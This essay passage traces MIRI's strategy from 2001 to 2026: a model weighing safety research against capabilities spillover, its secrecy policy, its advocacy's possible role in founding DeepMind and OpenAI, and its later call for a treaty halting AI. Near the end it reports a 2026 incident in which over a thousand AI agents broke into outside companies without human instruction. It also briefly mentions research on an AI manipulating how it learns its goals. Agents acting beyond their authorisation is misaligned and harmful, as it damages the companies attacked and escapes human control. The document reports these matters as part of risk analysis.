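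Yudkowsky had used similar proportions in 2001, when he expected the work on Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many hours as the rest of the work on AI. At that time he wanted the rest done soon anyway, but by 2013 he feared what other people would do with it. If his split was right, 90 per cent of a finished theory of Friendly AI would be a general theory of AI, which a careless group could use with any goal it liked. For example, a method that lets an AI rewrite itself a thousand times without breaking would work just as well for an AI built to make paperclips.

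He also said that a large academic field would appeal to him more if he could see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without anyone having learned to build an AGI five years earlier. Building a Friendly AI requires every discovery that building an AGI requires, plus others. In an open field, everyone learns of each discovery as soon as someone makes it, so people will probably know enough to build an AGI carelessly before they know enough to build a Friendly one. Everyone with that knowledge must then refrain from building an AGI until the remaining discoveries are made.

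Yudkowsky needed everybody to wait, and Karnofsky thought this could happen. He said that people had sometimes agreed not to do certain things with a dangerous technology until they were all ready, often with a government taking control. He suggested studying historical cases to see how working in the open had turned out. Amodei believed that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns, but a funder that turns down a field only slows it and doesn't make everybody wait.

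A team that kept its research secret would not need the rest of the world to hold back, but it would have to finish a Friendly AI before others built an AGI without its help. Muehlhauser called it quite reasonable to ask how a nonprofit could possibly do that. Neither side gave a good answer to the other's question in public, though MIRI says the participants edited the transcript partly to keep some of its content private.

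The worry could extend well beyond MIRI's own theorems. Amodei had heard Yudkowsky say several times that efforts to make science more honest might do harm, because they would speed up AI more than they would Friendly AI. Yudkowsky replied that this was harder to argue about scientific debate in particular. Anyone who takes the argument seriously can still find a reason to regret almost any improvement in how people think, so the size of the effects matters.

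### When a result does more harm than good

The safety margin model gives a rough test. Its margin M is C/b − S/a, where a and b are the units of safety and capabilities work that people do each year. Suppose that somebody publishes a result that saves safety researchers s units of work and capabilities researchers c units. The new margin is

M′ = (C − c)/b − (S − s)/a = M + s/a − c/b

The result therefore helps only if it saves more years of safety research (s/a) than of capabilities research (c/b).

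In the original example, one person works on safety and a hundred on capabilities, and the margin is −10 years. A result worth 2 units to safety and 300 to capabilities brings the theory two years closer and AGI three years closer, so publishing it moves the margin to −11. If the discoverer keeps it secret but still uses it, the margin improves to −8. Secrecy helps less if outsiders would have built on the result. If they would have contributed half of the two years saved, keeping it secret gives a margin of −9, and if they would have contributed all of it, the margin stays at −10.

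Only the speedup that publication adds should count against publishing. If another group would publish the same result a year later, both kinds of researcher will get it anyway, and the margin ends at about −11 whether or not the discoverer publishes first.

A result that saves capabilities researchers 300 researcher-years is extraordinary, since it equals three years of work by their whole field. Because so few people work on safety, a result that saves the safety field two years of work can save capabilities researchers up to 200 researcher-years before it does any harm. Most papers save them far less. The fear of spillover through results makes sense mainly for someone who expects a small group to find an idea worth centuries of ordinary work, as MIRI hoped to do.

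The test becomes stricter as safety research grows. With ten safety researchers instead of one, the same 2 units bring the theory only about ten weeks closer, and the result does harm if it saves capabilities researchers more than 20 researcher-years. Publishing everything could therefore be right while the field is tiny but wrong once it grows. However, nobody at MIRI could measure s or c for a result, even after finding it.

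### What was safe to discuss

By 2011 the Institute had a reputation for secrecy. Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had given up the idea of developing his AI in the open. In his 2011 list of research problems, Muehlhauser asked which were safe to discuss and which might be as dangerous as a man-made flu.

That year Muehlhauser also wrote *Open Problems*, a post proposing that people define the problems of Friendly AI publicly, as David Hilbert had done for mathematics with his list of 23 problems. A reader asked Muehlhauser whether this was a change of strategy, saying that the Manhattan Project would never have published a list of questions whose answers would let someone build a nuclear bomb. He answered that he planned to publish only problem definitions that reduced existential risk. When the reader asked for more, Muehlhauser said that he had no more substantive answer yet and knew of no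 change in strategy.

In *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that much of the technical agenda should stay secret, for the same reasons that one might hide the DNA of an artificial supervirus, but that some of it was safe to explain so that a broad research community could contribute. He listed as safe such problems as how to work out what people want from realistic models of how they decide, how to define what they would want after reflection, and how fast a self-improving system might advance. The proposed document would take two months of Yudkowsky's time and $40,000 for other contributors. Muehlhauser wanted it because newly persuaded people usually asked first about the technical agenda, and the Institute had explained little of it.

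The list was less obviously safe than he suggested. Two of its five named items concerned improved versions of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of predicting anything from data, and anybody building an AI would want better prediction. One commenter objected to a different part, the search for a formal way to give a program goals about the real world. The commenter argued that existing programs were safe because they maximised abstract mathematical functions, and that such a method would be a step towards disaster, but doubted that the Institute would find one. But the paperclip maker does need a goal about the real world, so research on how to specify one could help someone build that machine.

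In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom discussed more generally the harm that true information can do. He noted that people already accept some exceptions to the rule that knowledge is good, for example when researchers withhold information to avoid biasing a study. Those cases are easier to judge than MIRI's, because the researchers know what they are hiding and when they can reveal it.

### Publishing in the open

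Openness became much more attractive to MIRI when it turned to mathematics in 2013, because it now wanted outsiders to prove theorems. It posted unfinished drafts online and published its first technical agenda in 2014. One reader of *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* found claims about AI more plausible than before, partly because MIRI had become better at communicating.

MIRI's staff still worried that their safety research could speed up AI. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) quotes Salamon's recollection that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, was not dangerous before releasing it. Salamon pointed out that logical induction involved no practical engineering. MIRI had taken similar care with timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how an agent should choose when others can predict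 its choice.

The fear seems to have been unnecessary for logical induction and MIRI's decision theories. Soares wrote in 2018 that machine learning researchers were not using these results and were not supposed to. He valued such work because it left people less confused about how a mind can reason. His report is good evidence that the published mathematics had sped up capabilities research very little by then. But differential development also requires research to advance safety, and if nobody building AI uses a result, its value to safety depends on what somebody does with it later.

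### Private by default

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private. It would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

The subject of the research had also changed. In 2017 MIRI had started looking for new foundations for optimisation, the process by which an AI searches for good solutions. It wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. Soares did not expect the new methods to match the speed of existing ones, and he said they would not be used for tasks like sorting images any time soon. But he wanted them to be as broadly applicable as gradient descent and much easier to understand. A new general way to build AI could help capabilities researchers far more than a theorem about proofs could, so MIRI had better reason for secrecy than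 in 2016.

Soares explained the uncertainty with two examples. The first was interval arithmetic. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its answers, while interval arithmetic calculates a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of 2 might be given as between 1.41 and 1.42. Interval arithmetic takes careful thought to invent, but it does not make computers faster, and people use it only if they care about the size of their errors. If MIRI's discoveries were like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

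Probability theory cannot recognise a cat by itself, and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. But the theory was central to how people discovered machine learning. A discovery about safe AI might lead to new kinds of AI in the same way, perhaps five or ten years later. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance whether a discovery would have this effect, so he favoured long delays before release.

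The danger he described is greatest if AGI is far away. If deep learning was already close to AGI in 2018, he wrote, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence how people built it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would come, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it came soon. His caution is reasonable, but long delays are harmful in the same case where he thought they were most needed, because if AGI is decades away, outsiders could spend those decades building on what MIRI finds.

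His best argument was that the new policy would help researchers think more freely. Many at MIRI had been shying away from new ideas because they had not yet worked out whether the ideas could help capabilities research. They reported feeling less constrained at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the policy, a researcher could tell colleagues about an idea first and let MIRI decide later whether it was safe to publish. This could speed up research even if none of the ideas was dangerous. The evidence is the researchers' own reports, though, and people can feel that their thinking has improved without producing better results.

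Soares also thought that outsiders would lose little, because MIRI's ideas were still half-formed. He compared them to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered much about electricity and magnetism but could not put it into equations. Most scientists could ignore the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn them into a few lines of mathematics. But Soares also says that Maxwell did this by reading Faraday's work, which would have been impossible if Faraday had kept it private until he could state it clearly.

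### What secrecy cost

Soares conceded most of the obvious objections to secrecy and expected the drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge researchers, get less feedback from visitors and distant colleagues, and help outside researchers less. Donors would have less evidence that its work deserved support, and keeping secrets would create social and practical difficulties. MIRI would work to offset the effect on recruiting, and Soares was not very worried about helping outsiders less, but he expected MIRI to face the other drawbacks in full. He thought it could now bear them because it had more money than before and other organisations were doing much of the outreach.

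The policy did not stop MIRI from hiring. *2018 in Review* (2019) reports three new research staff since MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2017, including Edward Kmett, a well-known developer of Haskell, the programming language in which MIRI wrote much of its new code. MIRI expected to make six to eight hires by the end of 2019. Nobody knows who else might have joined if MIRI had published more papers.

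The loss of scrutiny was harder to offset. In the same 2018 post, Soares said he had found a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which had occupied MIRI's workshops five years earlier. He added that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." Until it appeared, outsiders could neither use the solution nor check it for mistakes. Yudkowsky himself had complained in 2013 that people did not try to break their ideas for Friendly AI. When research is private, only a few colleagues can look for flaws, and MIRI still chose its researchers partly because they shared its taste in problems.

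Secrecy also required a good deal of trust from donors. A reader of Muehlhauser's 2012 proposal asked whether any other Friendly AI organisation took donations and censored less, or not at all. A review for donors, *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, described MIRI as focusing on mathematics that academics were unlikely to produce. That is a good reason to fund MIRI, but also to want its results published, since outsiders could not expect to get them from anyone else.

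### The private research falls short

In December 2019, MIRI had called its progress steady, though it was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported Soares's view that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was going too slowly given how soon they thought AGI might come. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the project.

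In 2018 Soares had expected secrecy to speed up research considerably, but two years later slowness was one of his reasons for giving up, though he did not blame secrecy. This is only weak evidence against the policy, because most ambitious research fails and nobody ran the same project in public for comparison. More outside readers might have found a flaw in the theory sooner, if there was one, but they might equally have taken up the researchers' time with fruitless objections.

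If MIRI's research never produced a powerful new way to build AI, keeping it private probably prevented little harm. Outsiders also lost the chance to learn from the failure, because Soares described the work only in general terms. Another group with a similar idea could not tell which parts MIRI had tried or where they went wrong.

MIRI still published some of its research. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published a new mathematical framework for describing agents, and Evan Hubinger published an overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. But MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research, so outsiders could not use it to judge the private work. MIRI kept its largest donors despite the secrecy, and it held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because its plans were unsettled and partly because it had already received strong support.

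By 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that keeping results secret would be enough, even if it worked. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said that a handful of cooperating projects could not prevent somebody else from building AGI "3 months or 2 years later". Secrecy might give careful builders a lead of that length, but they would still need to know how to use that time.

### Which insights are missing

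Whether to publish or withhold research depends on what people still need to discover. *Three Stories for How AGI Comes Before FAI*, a 2019 essay about differential technological development, describes three ways people could learn enough to build an AGI but not a Friendly one.

In what the essay calls the roadblock story, safety requires an insight that AGI does not. The builders may see that their system has the wrong goals and still not know how to fix it. Like interval arithmetic, the missing insight does little for capabilities, so whoever finds it should normally publish it. But if people can find it only after they have the insights for AGI, earlier research cannot supply it. The essay suggests preparing for that case with contingency plans for building a Friendly AI if a particular capability arrived. Its example is a plan by Christiano for a world in which machines become much better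 at learning by imitation.

A roadblock can also arise when Friendly AI and AGI draw on the same insights. Suppose that a Friendly AI needs three insights and that any two of them are enough for an AGI. People can then build a careless AGI from the second discovery until the third. The essay recommends speeding up whichever insight would otherwise come last. Finding it sooner shortens the dangerous period, as long as it still comes last, while finding either of the others sooner can make the period start earlier. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because researchers have to guess the order of future discoveries.

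Secrecy is most harmful in the security story, where the builders think their system is safe but have overlooked a flaw. An insecure program may differ only slightly from a secure one, and the flaw is often easy to fix once someone finds it. The essay proposes a public list of likely flaws, modelled on the cheat sheets of OWASP, an organisation that catalogues software weaknesses. Careful builders would benefit from the list, and careless ones would probably learn little from it about making an AI more capable. The essay also considers promoting kinds of AI that are easier to secure, but expresses doubt that people can identify them. It cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that expert intuition needs a regular environment and long practice, and nobody has had long practice with AGI.

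The third story is about alchemy, the use of methods that work for reasons nobody understands. In a 2017 talk that the essay quotes, the researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht complained that the field relied heavily on batch normalisation, a trick that speeds up the training of neural networks, while knowing almost nothing about it. The essay recommends studying the components that are likely to fail in subtle ways and holding back the ones that should simply work. If an AGI needs both kinds, delaying the reliable ones gives people more time to understand the others.

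Publication is hardest to judge in this case. Explaining why a trick works helps people make AI reliable, and probably also helps them find a better trick. The same goes for a transparent replacement for gradient descent, which MIRI was looking for. The essay points out that an AGI made of poorly understood parts might be too unreliable to be dangerous, unless it could improve its own parts. One commenter feared that such a system would upgrade its predictions and plans but preserve a goal that was only roughly right. The commenter proposed an experiment in which a weak learning program pursues a goal it has learned from people, and the experimenter then swaps in a much stronger program. Researchers could publish the outcome with little risk of spillover.

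MIRI's 2018 policy let it treat these cases differently, since it could release any result it judged useful. But the policy kept all of them private by default, including flaws and warnings that would do the most good if published.

### Warnings that advertise

Withholding results does not prevent spillover through advocacy, because warning people about AGI also tells them that it may be possible and extremely powerful. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky imagined well-known AI researchers telling politicians that the country needed AI to fend off terrorists, and thought this might win them about $100 million. He was less sure that anyone could explain Friendly AI to politicians. People may hear that a technology could decide the future and forget the warning to wait until it is safe.

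The best-documented case is DeepMind. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at the Institute's Singularity Summit in 2010. That year, according to Cade Metz's New York Times article *Silicon Valley's Safe Space* (2021), Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, who was already funding the Institute. They started DeepMind that autumn with an investment from Thiel's firm.

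We can only guess what would have happened without the introduction. Hassabis had already founded a video game company and might have found another investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was another early backer of DeepMind, but he had become interested in AI through Yudkowsky's writing, so he might not have invested without the Institute either. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and large companies began to spend heavily on such networks. An AGI company would have found money much more easily after that. The introduction plausibly gave DeepMind a head start of about two years.

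In the safety margin model, that might matter very little or a great deal. If DeepMind did a tenth of the world's capabilities research during those two years, and nobody else would have done that work, AGI comes about ten weeks sooner. But Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and its rivals reacted. If the resulting competition permanently increased capabilities research by half, AGI in the example arrives after 20 years instead of 30. We can't determine which figure is closer to the truth from records of who met whom at a party.

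The link to OpenAI, founded in December 2015, is less direct. Early that year its co-founder Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog and described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In a May email to Elon Musk, which became public during a later lawsuit, he wrote that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI and that it would be good if somebody other than Google developed it first. These documents show that fear of AGI helped motivate the company's founding, but they show the influence of Bostrom and of Google's ownership of DeepMind more clearly than that of the Institute.

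In February 2023 Altman gave Yudkowsky much more credit, writing on Twitter that he had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for accelerating AGI. Altman is a good source on his own reasons for starting OpenAI but a much weaker one on DeepMind's funding, and he did not explain how Yudkowsky had been critical. He was also teasing Yudkowsky, who thought companies like Altman's might kill everyone. The remark is decent evidence that Yudkowsky influenced OpenAI's founders, but it does little to show that AGI would be further away without him.

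The 2013 transcript records a meeting with Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021, but it is little evidence of influence on the company. Amodei came as a critic who already had his own opinions about AI safety, and he spent much of the meeting disagreeing.

These companies also employed people to work on safety. In 2018 Soares described Christiano, then at OpenAI, as a top-tier researcher tackling the core problems directly. Legg and two DeepMind colleagues wrote a paper with Stuart Armstrong, by then also a research associate at MIRI, on how an AI could manipulate the process by which it learns its goals. In the original example, advocacy that recruits a second safety researcher leaves the margin unchanged at 10 years even if it also attracts 200 capabilities researchers, because the theory would take 20 years instead of 40 and AGI 10 years instead of 30. The world would still be worse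 off in one respect, because it would have 20 fewer years in which something else might improve its chances.

Advocacy may also affect whether builders use a safety theory once they have one, an effect the margin does not measure. A founder who fears AGI is more likely to look for such a theory and to delay a release that seems dangerous. But the same founder may believe that everyone else is more careless and conclude that the safest course is to build AGI first. Altman made a version of this argument in his email to Musk.

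MIRI had largely withdrawn from advocacy by 2018. Soares wrote that it aimed to make progress on the alignment problem itself rather than persuade the field to take AGI more seriously. He explained that most people who worried about AGI were already doing some kind of outreach, and that MIRI was better at research. He did not mention that MIRI's earlier outreach might have brought AGI closer.

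## From steering research to calling for a halt, 2021–2026

In 2018 MIRI was leaving advocacy to others so it could concentrate on research. By 2024 it had reversed those priorities. In its own history, MIRI says that by 2020 its leaders doubted that either its research or the field's would succeed in time, and that in 2023 it moved much of its effort to warning a broad audience.

### Why MIRI stopped expecting safety to finish first

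After the private research fell short in 2020, MIRI's leaders looked for a better plan but did not find one. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote, "I consider the present gameboard to look incredibly grim." In 2022 he announced, partly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity".

One reason was how soon AGI might arrive. MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median forecast was nine years, though one of them said 52. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. A deeper reason was that they thought the safety field, including MIRI, had made little of the progress needed. They believed most people in the field weren't working on the central questions.

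In the safety margin model, if the theory needs 40 units of work and AGI is nine years away, five researchers are enough to finish in time. Far more than five people worked on AI safety by 2023. MIRI's pessimism therefore came mostly from its view of how hard the problem was and how little of the field's work helped solve it. Outsiders cannot easily check that view, because it depends on MIRI's own idea of the central difficulty, and MIRI had no finished solution to judge other work against.

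Meanwhile the public had become more interested in AI risk. In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced by an international agreement. The article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive that autumn, attended a Senate forum where everyone was first asked for their probability of doom.

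In January 2024 Bourgon announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, an objective it summed up in its communications strategy as "Shut it Down". Bourgon conceded that such efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. Someone who lowers their estimate of the chance of a technical solution from 5 per cent to 1, and raises their estimate of the chance of a treaty from 1 per cent to 3, should switch plans even though they have become more pessimistic overall.

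One staff member dissented, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at public persuasion. Over the next one to three years, they expected more from influencing the people who ran the AI companies than from regulation. They were right about the timing, at least, since there was still no binding international limit on AI three years later.

A halt also needs a purpose, because a twenty-year delay produces hardly any theory if hardly anyone is doing useful safety research. Yudkowsky and Soares answered that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment at all. They wanted humanity to use the time to enhance human intelligence, for instance by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. In 2006 Yudkowsky had chosen AI over enhancement because he did not expect enhancement to arrive in time. A halt would remove that objection. It would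 also ease the worry raised at the 2011 workshop that research on emulation would produce brain-inspired AI first, but only if the halt covered that kind of AI too.

### Grace's case for slowing down

A year before MIRI announced its change, Katja Grace made a general case for delay in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She complained that people who feared AI had dismissed the idea without much thought. They had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence and had then given up, yet many of them still thought it delusional to ask large numbers of people not to build a dangerous one. She wanted them to be equally ambitious about both projects.

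Grace counted three things as slowing AI down: reducing progress in general, moving effort from dangerous work to other work, and halting certain kinds of work until they are safe. The second is close to differential technological development. She acknowledged that people had thought about it, but she had noticed much less interest in openly trying to slow AI.

Her evidence was that people often restrain valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year. Many countries have avoided human cloning and genetic editing without a treaty. Even when nobody objects to a technology, the economic pressure to develop it can be weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

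These cases are good evidence against the belief that people always pursue profitable technologies. They are weaker evidence for a permanent ban on AGI, because most of the restraints are incomplete. That is more dangerous for AGI than for nuclear power, since one AGI with the wrong goal might end the world. The vaccine case also shows that caution can kill people. But Grace was mainly arguing for delay. A year's delay gives eight billion people more time, which some of them may use to improve the situation. Public opinion can also change quickly, as it did when COVID spread in February 2020.

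She also questioned whether AI is really an arms race. In her simplest model of an arms race, a country loses one unit by building weapons, and a country that builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each country should therefore build, regardless of what the other does. Grace then supposed that if anybody builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which everyone loses ten units. If the other country abstains, building now loses one unit on average and abstaining loses nothing. If the other country builds, building loses six and abstaining loses ten. Each country should therefore do what it expects the other to do, and an agreement to abstain can hold if each believes the other will keep it.

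With those payoffs, the ordinary arms race returns if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent. Grace put the median AI researcher's estimate of extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, so a government that shared it would still race. But she had invented the payoffs, and a loss of ten units greatly understates how bad extinction would be. If disaster means losing a hundred units, a risk of about 8 per cent is enough to make abstaining the best response to a country that abstains. Whether governments are in an arms race therefore depends on how bad they think the disaster would be, as well as how likely they think it is.

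### The replies to Grace

Grace considered several objections from the blogger Scott Alexander. One was that a campaign to slow AI would mainly influence careful American companies, so careless or foreign ones might reach AGI first. Another was that it would offend friends in the companies who could help with safety. Grace replied that people outside the safety community could do the campaigning, and that China would have the same reason as America to avoid a machine that killed everyone. Her reply about China works only if the Chinese government believes in the danger, but the American government would have to believe in it too.

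Some people think faster progress now is safer, and Grace accepted that this is plausible. Computers would keep improving during a pause. If the computing power that a project can afford doubles every two years, the first project to resume after six years can use eight times as much as before, and its AI may improve more suddenly than it would have without the pause. This argument is much weaker if the pause also covers chips. People may also have only a limited ability to slow AI, and it might be better to save it for when there are more advanced systems to study. Both arguments are about when and how to pause.

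Others still hope that safety research can keep up. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would be good to have the option to slow or pause AI so that society and alignment research could "keep up with the advance of the technology". This hope is more modest than the Singularity Institute's in 2011 because it relies on being able to slow AI when necessary. MIRI went further than Anthropic and wanted governments to actually slow or pause AI.

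A third group denies that the danger is so great. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger. This is a direct objection to a halt, since somebody would have to decide who may train what. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that AI's critics had no standard argument that others could answer. The charge of unfalsifiability has some force against Yudkowsky, who can explain an AI's good behaviour by saying that it is not yet strong enough to misbehave. But a claim that is hard to test before a disaster can still be true, and the assurance that a superintelligence will behave well is equally hard to test.

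### What a halt would require

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's summary of its position (2026) includes a condition that the title omits, that the AI is built "using present methods". MIRI does not think a safe superintelligence is impossible, and Bourgon wrote in 2024 that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built one. MIRI says its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90 per cent without an aggressive response from governments. In October 2026 Soares put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 50 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*. The estimates are compatible because only the second has a time limit.

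MIRI's governance team compared four ways the world might handle advanced AI. In the first, countries build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop AI development, and later use it to impose a halt. In the second, the United States races to build advanced AI and control everyone else's. In the third, companies continue with little regulation. In the fourth, countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage. MIRI rated the risks as follows, where "lock-in" means a bad arrangement of power or values becomes permanent.

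| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The team's full agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), concludes that only the first, a halt, avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The ratings are the judgement of people who already favoured a halt. The low rating for risk of war, in particular, applies only if the important countries accept the halt. If one refuses, the others must either tolerate its AI project or stop it by force, as in Bostrom's 2002 example of the country that would not give up its assemblers. The team itself calls the halt difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy", because people would still have to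 learn how to make AI safe, which might take decades.

In November 2025 the team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. It proposes to halt dangerous advances while people keep the AI applications that are already safe. The methods discussed in Bourgon's interview with Clearer Thinking include tracking chips, limiting the size of training runs and inspecting facilities.

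These proposals contradict the first premise of Bostrom's 2002 argument, that people probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. They retain his second premise, that one breach may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and his conclusion that a dangerous technology should wait until people can protect themselves from it. The ban therefore has to work almost perfectly.

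Training a leading AI system now takes many thousands of advanced chips, unlike in 2002. This helps MIRI, because Bostrom limited his first premise to technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. If only five sites in the world could train a dangerous AI, the risk of any breach over thirty years would stay below 10 per cent as long as each site had less than about a 1-in-1,400 chance of a breach in any year. With a hundred sites, that chance would have to be below about 1 in 28,000. MIRI's plan therefore depends on keeping the number of sites small. But if better methods halved the computing power needed every year, a system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about a hundred in ten years. A long halt would have to restrict research into those methods too, and such research is much harder to detect than a building full of chips.

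MIRI also keeps the beneficial side of Bostrom's principle. Soares wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI, and researchers to prefer specialised uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, uses similar language for a different policy. It asks AI developers to spend at least 75 per cent of their computing power on serving users. That would direct very capable general systems towards medicine, whereas Soares does not want anyone to train such systems. MIRI's governance team also doubts the strategy of investing heavily in defensive technology, because some weapons, such as biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. MIRI now puts most of its effort into slowing dangerous work, the half of Bostrom's principle that it left out in 2011.

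### From a fringe idea to an open letter

By the autumn of 2026, much of the industry was discussing a slowdown. In what became known as the Hugging Face hack, more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into outside companies without human instruction. According to Townhall, over 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies then signed a letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier". Amodei, who had criticized Yudkowsky in 2013 and now headed Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability. Altman, Musk and Hassabis signed on within days. At the White House, the developers agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed similar calls from world leaders at the United Nations but asked for practical solutions.

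Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay on how to slow the AI race, sees little hope at present that America and China will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He proposes an international body to set standards instead. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a report on AI risk for the American government, predicted in an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the two countries would negotiate only after an AI had caused many deaths. They also said nobody yet had the technology to verify a halt in China.

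MIRI is more hopeful about China. On its updates page, it has collected official Chinese statements that it interprets as willingness to engage on AI governance. A treaty requires willingness to talk, but talking is a much smaller concession than letting foreigners inspect one's data centres.

### Was the early plan a mistake?

If a halt is the right strategy now, it may have been right earlier too. In late 2025, Wei Dai returned to the old debate in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, arguing that MIRI's plan of about 2013, to build a world-changing Friendly AI, was bad even given what people knew then. He deliberately did not rely on the later discovery that alignment was hard.

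Dai gave five reasons. The plan put MIRI's controversial moral philosophy into a powerful machine. A small team could not have found every hidden problem, so only a reckless team would have switched its AI on. Success would have given a few people enormous power. Most people would not have agreed to this if they had known. Finally, the plan predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for advocates of a pause to get attention. Dai had advised the Institute as early as 2004 to put more of its resources into warning about unsafe AI and studying how to enhance human intelligence.

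Steven Byrnes, who described his answer as a quarter devil's advocacy, separated the plan to build an AI from the publicity about AI's dangers. He doubted that Hassabis had founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, since DeepMind took a very different technical approach and probably didn't expect MIRI to build anything powerful. The publicity may well have brought AGI closer, but it also helped to create the field of alignment, and Dai himself had recommended more of it. This answers Dai's fifth reason well, because Yudkowsky's known links to DeepMind, an introduction and an investor, didn't require a plan to build Friendly AI.

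Byrnes replied that the other four would apply to anyone's superintelligence, including one built by a large international project. He suggested that the defenders of MIRI's plan had always thought it very bad, but better than the others. He believed that superintelligence needed ideas more than computing power, so people could delay it but not prevent it. If he is right, MIRI's present plan has the same weakness. He was also sceptical of enhancement, because the geniuses alive today have done more for capabilities than for safety, and extra ones might simply speed up both.

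Another commenter, who had entered the field after reading Yudkowsky around 2011, would have supported using a Friendly AI if its makers had a real solution and had checked it many times. Dai rightly replied that cryptographers have published proofs that widely used systems were secure, and others found years later that an assumption was wrong. Cryptography is an easier subject, and thousands of people try to break its results. A secretive team in a hurry would have no comparable check.

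Oliver Habryka, who had spent time with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, disputed that this had been the plan. He remembered a strategy of making technical progress, building a public research field and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. The record supports each of them in part. Yudkowsky talked in 2013 as if MIRI, or a group much like it, would build the AI, while Muehlhauser hoped MIRI would never have to. In practice, MIRI proved theorems and held workshops. Dai's objections are strong against switching on an AI, which MIRI never came close to doing, but much weaker against the theorems, which would also have been useful to someone who wanted a pause.

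A MIRI campaign for a halt in 2013 would probably have failed, because few politicians had heard of the danger and MIRI had no impressive AI to point to. But a decade of work on chip tracking and inspections might have left governments better prepared. Habryka conceded that enhancing human intelligence now looks like a much better bet than it did to those who argued for building the AI. He also noted that Yudkowsky had expressed a good deal of uncertainty at the time.

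### The arguments of 2013 after thirteen years

Karnofsky wanted to wait for advanced AI tools that would make the research much easier. Such tools now exist in mathematics, the subject MIRI chose in 2013. According to Townhall, unreleased systems from OpenAI and Anthropic have solved hundreds of open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem. They may soon do the same in AI research. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research. Karnofsky was right that the tools would come, but Yudkowsky's fear that there would then be little time to use them also looks reasonable.

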